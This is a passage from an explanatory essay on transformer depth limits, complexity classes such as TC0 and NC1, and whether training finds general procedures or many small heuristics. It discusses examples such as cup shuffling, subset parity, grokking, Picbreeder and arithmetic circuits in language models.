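This limit matters because some problems that people care about probably lie outside TC0. The standard example is a shuffling game.

Suppose somebody shuffles a row of five cups 1,024 times, and the task is to work out from the list of shuffles where each cup ends up. Following the cups one shuffle at a time takes 1,024 dependent steps. However, any two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, and five cups have only $5! = 120$ possible shuffles, so a table with $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries is enough to combine any two. Looking up adjacent pairs in parallel reduces 1,024 shuffles to 512, and ten such rounds reduce them to one. In general, the method takes $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ shuffles, and each round takes a fixed depth of two-input gates, so the problem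 is in NC1.

A threshold circuit of constant depth can track two cups, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. Such circuits can also track three or four cups, even though the order of the shuffles then matters. Nobody has found one for five cups, and in 1989 David Barrington gave a strong reason to think that none exists. He proved that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a question about five cups. A constant-depth threshold circuit for five cups would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1, and the class of problems these circuits can solve would equal NC1.

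The proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. Shuffle A moves each cup one step around the loop of places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1. Shuffle B moves each cup one step around a different loop, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 and back to 1. The AND of two bits is computed by doing A, then B, then undoing A, then undoing B, but skipping both steps that use A if the first bit is 0 and both steps that use B if the second bit is 0. If either bit is 0, any remaining steps cancel and every cup ends up where it started. If both are 1, the cups from places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up in places 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4, so none is where it started.

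That final arrangement is again a single loop through all five places, so it can serve as the input to another gate of the same kind. Each level of gates multiplies the number of shuffles by at most four. A circuit of depth $d$ therefore becomes at most $4^d$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ is proportional to $\log n$. With four cups or fewer, the method stops working after a few levels, because the nested moves return every cup to its starting place whatever the bits are.

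### One more round doubles the length

The cups are an example of an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues asked in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) how many layers a transformer needs to imitate an automaton. Combining steps in pairs works for every automaton, so about $\log n$ layers are enough for $n$ symbols.

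Many automata need only a constant number of layers, however long the input. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any automaton can be split into simple components, some of which store the most recent event while others permute their states as the cups do. A constant number of layers is enough if no component is as complicated as five-cup shuffling. Two layers of attention can track a walker who steps left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. The researchers call these solutions shortcuts because they have far fewer layers than the automaton has steps, but each is correct for every input of the length it was designed for. Their existence does not guarantee that training will find them in a form that also works on other inputs.

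In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of layers grow in proportion to $\log n$. Such a transformer can follow the cups or any other automaton. It can also decide whether two points in a network of links are connected, which a fixed-depth transformer cannot do if the standard conjectures hold. It finds connections by doubling again. If each point has a list of everything within eight links of it, one round of combining lists extends this to sixteen. A treasure hunt with a hundred clues can be shortened in the same way if a hunter stands at every clue. Each hunter learns what lies one clue ahead, then two, then four, and the whole route is known after seven rounds.

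This makes the shuffle example a much weaker explanation of what real models get wrong. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens. Even if every token were a shuffle, eleven rounds would be enough, and at four layers a round they would take up 44 of its 96 layers. If a model of that size loses track of twenty shuffles, it must have failed to learn the method or have learned something else, because it has more than enough layers to track them.

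### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues base their case for more serial computation on problems that doubling doesn't help with. They define a problem as parallel if it is in TC and as inherently serial if it isn't. Under this definition, tracking the five cups is a parallel problem, though a fixed-depth transformer probably can't do it at every length. Their web companion also counts problems inside TC but outside TC0 as serial.

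Their simplest example is Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of black and white cells. At each tick, a table with eight entries determines each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, the cells can run any computer program. Predicting a cell's colour many ticks ahead is therefore P-complete. If a circuit in TC could always do it, every problem in P would be in TC.

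A network can still skip ahead if it stores a large enough table. The colour of a cell $k$ ticks from now depends only on the $2k+1$ cells nearest to it, so a table with $2^{2k+1}$ entries can jump $k$ ticks at once. A feed-forward block in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, enough to give one to each of the $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns of fifteen cells and so jump seven ticks. With attention collecting the neighbouring cells, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could in principle predict $96 \times 7 = 672$ ticks ahead in one forward pass. Jumping eight ticks per layer would require a table four times as large, which needs 131,072 neurons, or about 2.7 times as many as a GPT-3 block has. Doubling the number of layers would double the number of ticks the network could predict.

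The calculation shows that depth is valuable, but theorems about depth don't establish what any particular model can do. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a finished network is a single circuit with a maximum input length, and 672 dependent steps is a large number. The theorems also concern the hardest inputs, and others can be much easier. For example, a row of white cells under Rule 110 stays white forever, so we can predict it without computing any steps.

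Liu and colleagues make a similar case for colliding bodies. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls, so a parallel method that could always predict where the balls go would speed up every other program. Liu and colleagues extend this to video. A model that records every object's position and speed can work out the next frame with little computation. If it loses track of an object that has passed behind something, it has to replay all the collisions since it last had a reliable view. They suggest that this may be why video generators often produce physically inconsistent scenes, but they don't test it, and too little training data on hidden objects might have the same effect.

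Their other examples are decision problems and mathematical questions. They prove that making good choices in some of the decision problems requires serial computation, and they hypothesise that answering the mathematical questions does too.

They also prove that a diffusion model built from a constant-depth network can only solve problems in TC0, even if it runs for hundreds of steps. Diffusion models make pictures (and sometimes text) by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. According to an earlier theorem, the gap between the model's output and its target shrinks roughly in proportion to $D/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $D$ measures how many independent ways the data can vary. For a fixed $D$ and a fixed tolerance, a certain number of steps is therefore enough, and any more add almost nothing. Stacking that many copies of a constant-depth network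 still gives constant depth. Because the output depends on random noise, the proof runs many of these stacks in parallel and takes a majority vote, which keeps the whole circuit in TC0.

This agrees with experiments that the companion collects. Language diffusion models hardly improved between 32 and 1,024 steps, and a model that estimates distances in photographs did about as well with 5 steps as with 100. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not apply if $D$ grows with the problem. One would expect $D$ to grow for larger Sudokus, so the useful number of steps may grow too.

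They recommend that designers build models whose running time can grow with the problem, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly, although they warn that recurrence and depth often make training harder. They also recommend that hardware makers work on faster individual processors as well as on more of them, and that benchmarks list inherently serial problems as a separate category. When a task is too serial for the available models, they advise changing the task. For example, nobody can quickly predict the position of every particle in a room, but a model can predict temperature and pressure without those positions.

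As practical evidence, the companion cites a network for controlling a simulated humanoid body, where doubling the depth helped more than making the layers sixteen times as wide. It also describes the history of deep learning as a series of bottlenecks overcome by serial computation, and claims that each breakthrough in image recognition used a deeper network rather than a wider one. Wide Residual Networks are a counterexample, because they outperformed a much deeper and thinner network. Depth can also help for reasons unrelated to complexity classes, such as making a network easier to train or letting it reuse features. Liu and colleagues themselves say that nobody has proved that classifying images requires depth.

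### What nobody has proved

Merrill and Sabharwal prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a fixed-depth transformer's forward pass stays inside TC0. The claim that the five cups lie outside TC0 depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and the same claim about Rule 110 depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P. Liu and colleagues write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, but the proof depends on a conjecture of this kind, as their companion paper makes clear. The conjecture about P is safer, because even if TC0 turned out to equal NC1, Rule 110 could still be an example of a limit, though the cups could not.

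Whether TC0 equals NC1 is probably still an open question. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, listed it as open on 10 August 2026, but AI systems have since settled many old problems in the field, so that listing could be out of date. In October OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 groups of open problems. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that these did not include a proof that P ≠ NP, or that some problems in NEXP, a class far larger than P, have no polynomial-size circuits. No proof that TC0 and NC1 are equal or different appears to have been announced by early December, and in November Antonelli and colleagues still characterised the two classes separately.

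The limits that mathematicians have proved for threshold circuits are remarkably weak. According to *TC0 wires*, the best result for parity is from 1997 and states that a circuit of depth $d$ needs about

$$n^{1 + 2.41^{-d}}$$

wires. For a million bits and a depth of three, this is 2.7 million wires, leaving aside constant factors. At a depth of ten it is only about 2,000 more than the million needed to connect each bit once. Yet a modest improvement would be enough. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that if a bound of this form holds for an NC1-complete problem, with every number above 1 in place of 2.41, then TC0 and NC1 differ.

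Progress on size has been slow even at a depth of two. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved that a certain very hard function needs nearly $n^{2.5}$ gates. Previous bounds had been below $n^2$ for a decade. An OpenAI preprint of November 2026 contains an argument that circuits of any depth need at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive $a$, to check whether a list contains a duplicate. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to $n$, and independent specialists have yet to verify the new one. Even if the new bound holds, it doesn't separate TC0 from any other class, because a shallow circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

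A known obstacle is that a common method of proving what small circuits cannot compute probably does not work for TC0. The method relies on finding a property that is easy to test and that most functions have, but that no function computed by small circuits of the given kind has. TC0 circuits can probably compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If so, no such property exists for TC0.

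Most complexity theorists, including Liu and colleagues, nevertheless believe that the classes differ. Such a consensus is somewhat weaker evidence than it was in the summer of 2026, because in October AI systems refuted three widely believed conjectures about how long particular problems take. They also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, on which experts had been divided. Two of the refutations reduced the expected running time only slightly, in one case from $n^2$ to $n^{1.9992}$. Showing that the five-cups problem is in TC0 would be a much bigger discovery, since it would mean that every problem in NC1 can be solved in constant depth.

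### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits do have complete proofs, but each applies to a more restricted situation. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, consider plain feed-forward networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero. The network receives $n$ bits, one for each of the first $n$ prime numbers, and must multiply together the square roots of the primes whose bit is 1. With the bits for 2 and 5 on, for instance, the answer is $\sqrt{10}$. A network with two neurons in most layers can do this in $n+1$ layers by multiplying in one prime at a time. A network with $d$ layers of width $w$ can do it only if

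$$w^d \geq C \cdot 2^n$$

for some constant $C$.

The proof counts the routes through the network from input to output, of which there are about $w^d$. Each route has a fixed strength, the product of the weights along it. An input switches some routes on and others off, and the output is the sum of the strengths of those that are on, so every possible output is a sum of numbers from the same list of about $w^d$ strengths. But the $2^n$ possible outputs are square roots, and a theorem of number theory shows that none of them is a combination of the others with fractions as coefficients, so a list shorter than $2^n$ can't generate them all. With layers as wide as GPT-3's feed-forward blocks, a thousand bits would require about 64 layers.

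This holds for every possible choice of weights, but it requires the network's answer to be exact, to infinitely many decimal places. If a rounded answer will do, a circuit in TC0 can add the logarithms of the chosen numbers and convert the total back. Krishnan and Mossel also show why nobody has proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no answers. Two of these neurons can reproduce a threshold gate exactly, so proving a depth limit for the networks would also prove one for threshold circuits, which would be a breakthrough on TC0.

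In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a bound for transformers themselves that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. In their task, the model is given several tables and must look up a value in one, look up the result in the next, and so on. For any fixed number of layers $L$, a transformer that reads from left to right needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to do $L$ lookups, while one more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof works by tracking how much information each position can pass on to later ones. A transformer in which every position can also see later ones doesn't need this width, even with far fewer layers. For a deep model the exponent is tiny, so the theorem doesn't rule out any realistic width, but it does show that an extra layer can greatly reduce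 the width needed.

The TC0 result implies another limit. The circuits that imitate a transformer need very little working memory when a computer evaluates them one gate at a time, and by a classic theorem, some problems need more. One is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. No fixed-depth transformer can do this in a single forward pass for every board. But ordinary computers probably can't do it in a reasonable time either, so we learn little from this example about what a transformer loses by being shallow.

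### Faster attention would not add depth

One of the conjectures that fell in October 2026 did support a different part of transformer theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for $n$ yes/no variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some positive $c$. A strong version, known as SETH, adds that with enough variables in each condition, no algorithm does much better than trying all $2^n$ combinations. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that OpenAI's algorithm takes only about

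$$2^{n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}}$$

steps for any fixed number of variables per condition, up to a constant in the exponent. Both hypotheses are therefore false.

Theorists had used SETH to argue that attention is unavoidably slow. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which means about five billion comparisons for 100,000 tokens. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that if SETH is true and the numbers involved can be large enough, no algorithm can even approximate attention's output for $n$ tokens in much less than $n^2$ time. That argument no longer works, but its conclusion may still be correct. As Fortnow points out, the failure of the two hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. One such consequence is that no algorithm can search a large collection of bit strings for two with no 1 in common much faster than by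 checking every pair. Researchers can still assume this directly and derive limits on attention from it.

The results about depth do not use either hypothesis. SETH is a claim about the total number of steps, while TC0 and NC1 differ in how many steps must happen in sequence. A much faster way to compute attention would reduce the work in each layer of GPT-3, but its 96 layers would still run in sequence.

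Faster algorithms can help prove limits on circuits. To obtain their bound at depth two, Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates how often such circuits output "yes" and runs slightly faster than trying every input. They then used a method of Ryan Williams to convert this algorithm into a lower bound.

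## Does training find many small rules or one general procedure?

A transformer of GPT-3's size has enough layers to follow a long series of cup shuffles by a general method, and enough neurons to store a huge number of separate rules instead. Training determines which it learns. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so in practice it finds a solution only if a path of small improvements leads there, and some very simple procedures have no such path.

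### A simple rule that is hard to find

Suppose somebody secretly picks 10 positions in a string of 50 bits. For each random string, the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings with their answers and has to predict the answers for new strings. This is the subset parity problem. A learner that knew the positions could use the threshold circuit for parity, which needs only 11 gates for ten bits. But there are

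$$\binom{50}{10} = 10{,}272{,}278{,}170$$

subsets to choose from, and a nearly correct guess is no better than a random one. A learner with nine of the ten positions is right whenever the missing bit is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1, so it scores 50%. Every other wrong subset also scores 50%, because the guess and the truth differ by the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, and that parity is odd for exactly half of all strings.

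The examples contain enough information to identify the right subset. A wrong subset fits each random example with probability one half, so after 50 examples the chance that any wrong subset still fits them all is about 1 in 100,000. The right subset is also not hard to find. Each example is a linear equation in 50 unknowns, in an arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, and with 60 examples a student can nearly always solve the problem by eliminating the unknowns one by one.

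Parity is hard for gradient descent because gradient descent usually works with averages over many examples. In 1998 Michael Kearns studied learners that can't see individual examples and can only ask for such averages, each with some error. To find $k$ hidden positions among $n$, these learners need a number of queries that grows as $n^k$, about as fast as the number of candidate sets of positions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the same reasoning gives a bound for gradient descent on any architecture, if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise.

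This limit depends on how the network is set up and trained, so it does not prove that no neural network can learn parity. Abbe and Sandon's *On the universality of deep learning* proves that gradient descent can learn parities, and anything else an efficient algorithm can learn, if it takes one example at a time and starts from a specially designed network. The starting weights are chosen so that the updates carry out another learning algorithm. With large batches, averaging removes the details of single examples and the limit applies again. Abbe and Sandon see little practical reason to train networks this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that these bounds apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution of examples, and are not an unconditional limit on computation.

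Ordinary networks can learn small parity problems. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four hidden positions, and each kind succeeded in at least a fifth of runs at some step size. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, as some random searches would, which suggests that training was not searching at random. A neuron with random weights does not compute an exact parity function, so its output has a very faint correlation with every parity function. The first gradients therefore differ slightly for the right positions, and training amplifies the difference. The number of steps still grows roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, where $n$ is the string length and $k$ is the number of hidden positions, so finding ten hidden positions among fifty would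 take far too many steps.

### Partial steps

The problem becomes easy if a teacher also supplies the running parity after each hidden position. The learner then has at most 50 candidates for the first position, 49 for the next and so on, or 455 in total instead of ten billion. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing even one of three hidden bits leaves a two-bit problem, and the number of examples needed then grows roughly with the length of the string rather than with its square.

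*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to build up parity one bit at a time. In each phase the model learns an intermediate token that the next phase can use, and this works much better than only presenting the examples in a helpful order.

The choice of examples matters too. If a string contains a single 1, the answer shows whether the 1's position is in the subset. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) cites a proof that a two-layer network needs less time and fewer examples if it trains first on strings with few 1s.

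Language has many partial steps of this kind. A model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then which words tend to follow which, then some grammar, and each helps before the next is learned. Training therefore favours solutions whose parts are useful on their own. But a network can also replace its early rules with something more general, so training need not end with a large collection of small rules.

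### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers sometimes generalise long after they have fitted their training data. The tasks were sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that modulo 113, $100 + 20 = 7$. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ such sums, and a typical experiment trains on about 30% of them. The network soon gets all the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the training sums. If training continues on the same sums, the network eventually gets the others right as well. Power and colleagues called this grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a run on division modulo 97 in which a transformer fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. For most of that time its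 accuracy on new problems was close to zero.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a small transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. It represents a number $a$ by the angle $2\pi k a/113$ on a circle, for a few different values of $k$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

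Finally it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is almost as high. With $k=40$, the same answer would score $-0.61$, so a few frequencies together distinguish the right answer from the others. The researchers confirmed this account by disabling parts of the network.

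The network had therefore replaced a memorised table with one compact procedure. A transformer with a single layer can carry out this procedure, so it is not a long chain of reasoning. It covers all 12,769 sums, but its generality is limited because the network never has to handle numbers larger than those in the sums.

The usual explanation for the switch is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of sums separately takes more total weight than the trigonometric method, so once the network has partly developed both, weight decay favours the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular structure forms gradually while accuracy on new sums is still poor. Accuracy jumps suddenly late in training, when the memorised answers are removed. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers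 have observed grokking without it, and even while the weights were growing.

Later work found similar algorithms for other operations of the same mathematical type. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that grokking also occurs on subset parity with a few hidden positions. The networks in these studies are small and train many times on a limited set of examples that follow an exact rule, whereas a large language model learns thousands of skills at once from text that mostly appears only a few times in training.

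### Two ways of following the cups

Tracking shuffled cups is a better test of multi-step computation. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After every shuffle, the model had to predict the current arrangement in a single forward pass. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, an open model with 12 layers. A model that handled one shuffle per layer would get through only about a dozen, but combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, covers all 100 in seven rounds.

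The models learned one of two versions of the pairwise method. The first, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, uses only pairwise combination. In the second, the parity-associative algorithm, the model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. That rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model uses pairwise combination to choose among the rest.

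Li and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to tell the versions apart. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the arrangement from the activity in each layer. The sequence length for which this worked grew roughly exponentially with depth, as the pairwise method predicts. In some models, probes could also read whether the arrangement was odd or even (its parity) from early layers, long before they could read the arrangement itself. For three objects, the probe at that stage gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if those layers encode only parity.

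Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence and reran the model with part of its activity copied from the original run. If the original answer came back, the copied part had carried the relevant information. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they had to copy from the start of the sequence, because the effect of the first shuffle had moved further along. The parity models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the plain models did so at more than about 3%.

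Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly their training length and then failed quite suddenly, but the plain models generally stayed accurate at longer lengths than the parity models. The parity models still correctly predicted odd or even at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong. In a separate experiment that increased the length in stages, plain models trained on 25 shuffles could handle 50, but parity models could not.

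Parity offers a quick gain early in training. With three objects, it reduces the six possible arrangements to three, and the model only has to count the odd shuffles. The parity models learned parity for the full 100 shuffles before they learned the arrangements, while the plain models learned both together. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li says that models which use a heuristic early on start to build it into their mechanisms and tend to generalise worse.

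The mathematics suggests why the rest is then harder to learn. If three cups sit at the corners of a triangle, an even shuffle rotates the triangle or leaves it alone, and an odd one flips it over. After a flip, a clockwise turn has the opposite effect on the original order, so the model needs the parity of each stretch to combine the rotations correctly. A model that learned parity separately has to recombine it with the rotations. Li and colleagues found signs that the parity models did this in a brittle way that varied from run to run. When they used an extra training signal to make early layers store parity, the models typically generalised better if those layers also had to keep the original shuffle.

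Whether a model picks up the heuristic depends partly on chance, since the order of the training data alone could change the outcome. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended towards the plain version, those trained from random weights tended towards parity, and GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Training on parity first pushed Pythia models towards the parity version even if they were pretrained on text. Training first on artificial documents with recurring topics pushed untrained models towards the plain version.

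So the model still learned a general method, but the heuristic became part of it and made it less reliable. Li and colleagues caution that another mechanism could produce the same patterns, and they leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in ordinary text. MIT suggests that larger models would behave similarly because size made little difference in the experiments, but these used only small models and artificial data.

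### Is training a search for programs?

Many researchers who study the insides of networks believe that results like these are typical. They see deep learning as a workable form of program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces the data. A program in this sense is a solution composed of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs, and these researchers think training favours simple programs over complicated ones.

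The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. In theory it can learn any pattern that a computer could generate, but no computer can run it. The proposal is that gradient descent reaches similar results by a very different method.

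Grokking is the clearest evidence for a general procedure, since the network ends up with the shorter of two solutions that both fit the data. Supporters of this view also point to image recognition. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections in the network InceptionV1 and found a car detector that takes its input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those depend on detectors for edges and curves, which the network also uses for many other objects, whereas a lookup table would not share parts in this way.

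In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on real labels, and it generalised well. When they trained the same network on random labels, it memorised the entire training set and learned nothing that applied to new images. These results don't favour one general procedure over a collection of heuristics. Supporters of the general procedure reason that training finds a short program that produces the real labels, and that no such program exists for random labels. But a network that first learned whatever small rules applied to many photographs would behave the same way.

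Subset parity is a difficult case for the proposal. Specifying 10 positions out of 50 takes only 34 bits, so the rule is a very short program. Solomonoff induction would find it from a modest number of examples, but ordinary gradient descent practically never would. If training favours simple programs, it must favour those it can build in useful steps, which need not be the shortest. Some supporters accept this and suggest that gradient descent reaches complex programs by adding to simpler ones instead of searching blindly. The shuffle experiments fit this suggestion, including its drawback that an early step can lead to a worse program.

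The proposal's meaning is also unclear, because programs are discrete while weights vary continuously. One could gradually change a network's weights from the memorised table to the trigonometric method, and no point would mark the change from one program to the other. Supporters acknowledge that they don't yet have a definition that solves this. Without one, a large bag of heuristics also counts as a long program.

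Most networks also look messy inside. Supporters reply that a program can be present but hard to read. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that runs Atari games and failed to recover how it works, although it certainly runs programs. Their result is a fair warning against concluding too much from messiness. But if a program can be this hard to find, failing to find one rarely counts against the proposal. The clear cases of finding a program come mostly from small or unusually readable networks.

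### Two networks that draw the same skull

A rival view is that the apparent mess inside networks is real. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and can vary it independently of the others.

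Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that turned the coordinates of a pixel into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site made variations of the networks behind them. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

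Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same design as the skull network but new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Because the only inputs are coordinates, one can also draw each neuron's response as a picture. In the original Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

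Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing weights in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order of discovery. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull first became symmetrical, then resembled a face and only later a skull, so each stage reused the one before. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly and learned the two sides separately.

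Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself. In 2011 Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm fixed pictures to reproduce, and it also produced bloated networks. Sheppard and colleagues made gradient descent produce more regular representations by training a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first, and penalising the first for activity that the second couldn't reconstruct. With this penalty and weight decay, a transformer grokked modular division in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

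Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether sharing weights helps a network keep what it has learned when it is trained further. Suppose a network computes $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign, and uses one weight for the slope on both sides of zero. If it learns a slightly steeper slope from positive numbers, its answers for negative numbers change to match. An ordinarily trained network has no shared weight for the slope, so training on one side tends to spoil its answers on the other. In this task and in a picture-drawing task, unified networks, which share weights in this way, forgot much less than ordinary ones after repeated training on part of the range. The advantage depends on the new data fitting the regularity the network already has, and even a compatible change can remove the advantage if the change is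 too large. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote Kumar's and Sheppard's papers, so this result is not independent support for them.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained skull network when they looked at combinations of neurons and at random directions of change in the weights. This is evidence against the objection that the network is equally orderly but spreads each feature over many neurons. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the trained network saw every pixel of one picture, so it had no new cases to get right and little in its training favoured learning symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, perhaps through something like grokking, but they leave that experiment to others.

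The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025 GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Fractured mechanisms would produce such inconsistencies, but a gap in the training data could too. Their disappearance in a later model is just as ambiguous, because a network can give the right output everywhere and still be disorganised inside, as in the skull example.

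For the same reason, a fractured network can still generalise well if its separate mechanisms cover all the cases. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to cause problems where data are scarce, especially at the frontiers of knowledge, where they suspect models will handle new material clumsily. AI systems have since settled long-standing open problems in complexity theory. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction, but we can't infer from them how the networks involved are organised.

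## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic and play Othello?

Researchers test whether a network contains one general procedure or many small rules by recording and altering its activity as it runs. They mostly use probes, interventions and circuit tracing.

Probes like those in the cup-shuffling experiments show whether a network's activity contains a piece of information, but not whether the network uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the information from something simpler, such as a copy of the input. A linear probe is much less able to do this, because it can only take a weighted sum of the activity.

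Researchers test whether the network uses the information by switching off part of the network (ablation) or copying in activity from a different input (patching). A large change in the output shows that the part matters for that input, but not what it computes. A small change is harder to interpret, because another part may have done the same job.

Circuit tracing, as Anthropic published it in 2025, follows the route from input to answer. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's feed-forward blocks. It has millions of features, which are easier to label than neurons, and few are active at once. For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer, and show the results in a diagram. The diagram can only be as accurate as the stand-in. Even the largest stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, reproduces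 the blocks' output with an error of about 22%. The diagrams also don't explain why an attention head focuses on one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers therefore check them by intervening on the real model.

### Sums from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used bare arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those that the model answered correctly in one forward pass.

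The researchers looked for the parts involved by rerunning each sum with one component's activity taken from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how far this moved the model towards the other answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the 32 layers then produce the answer. When they replaced the activity of every other component with its average, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later blocks, or 1.5%, were enough.

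Most of these neurons follow simple rules. Like the neuron that combines "Michael" with basketball, each detects a pattern and raises the scores of answers that go with it. Some are active when one of the two numbers or the result falls within a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division or contains certain digits, and others when the two numbers are identical.

The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 activates several of them. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another is active when the result ends in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and a further rule, for example one for results between 140 and 160, would leave only 158. A third neuron is active when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. A neuron that depends on only one of the two numbers can't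 raise the right answer's score by itself, but it often supplies information to later neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They counted a neuron as a match if the sums that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covers, which means that many neurons follow their rule only roughly. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

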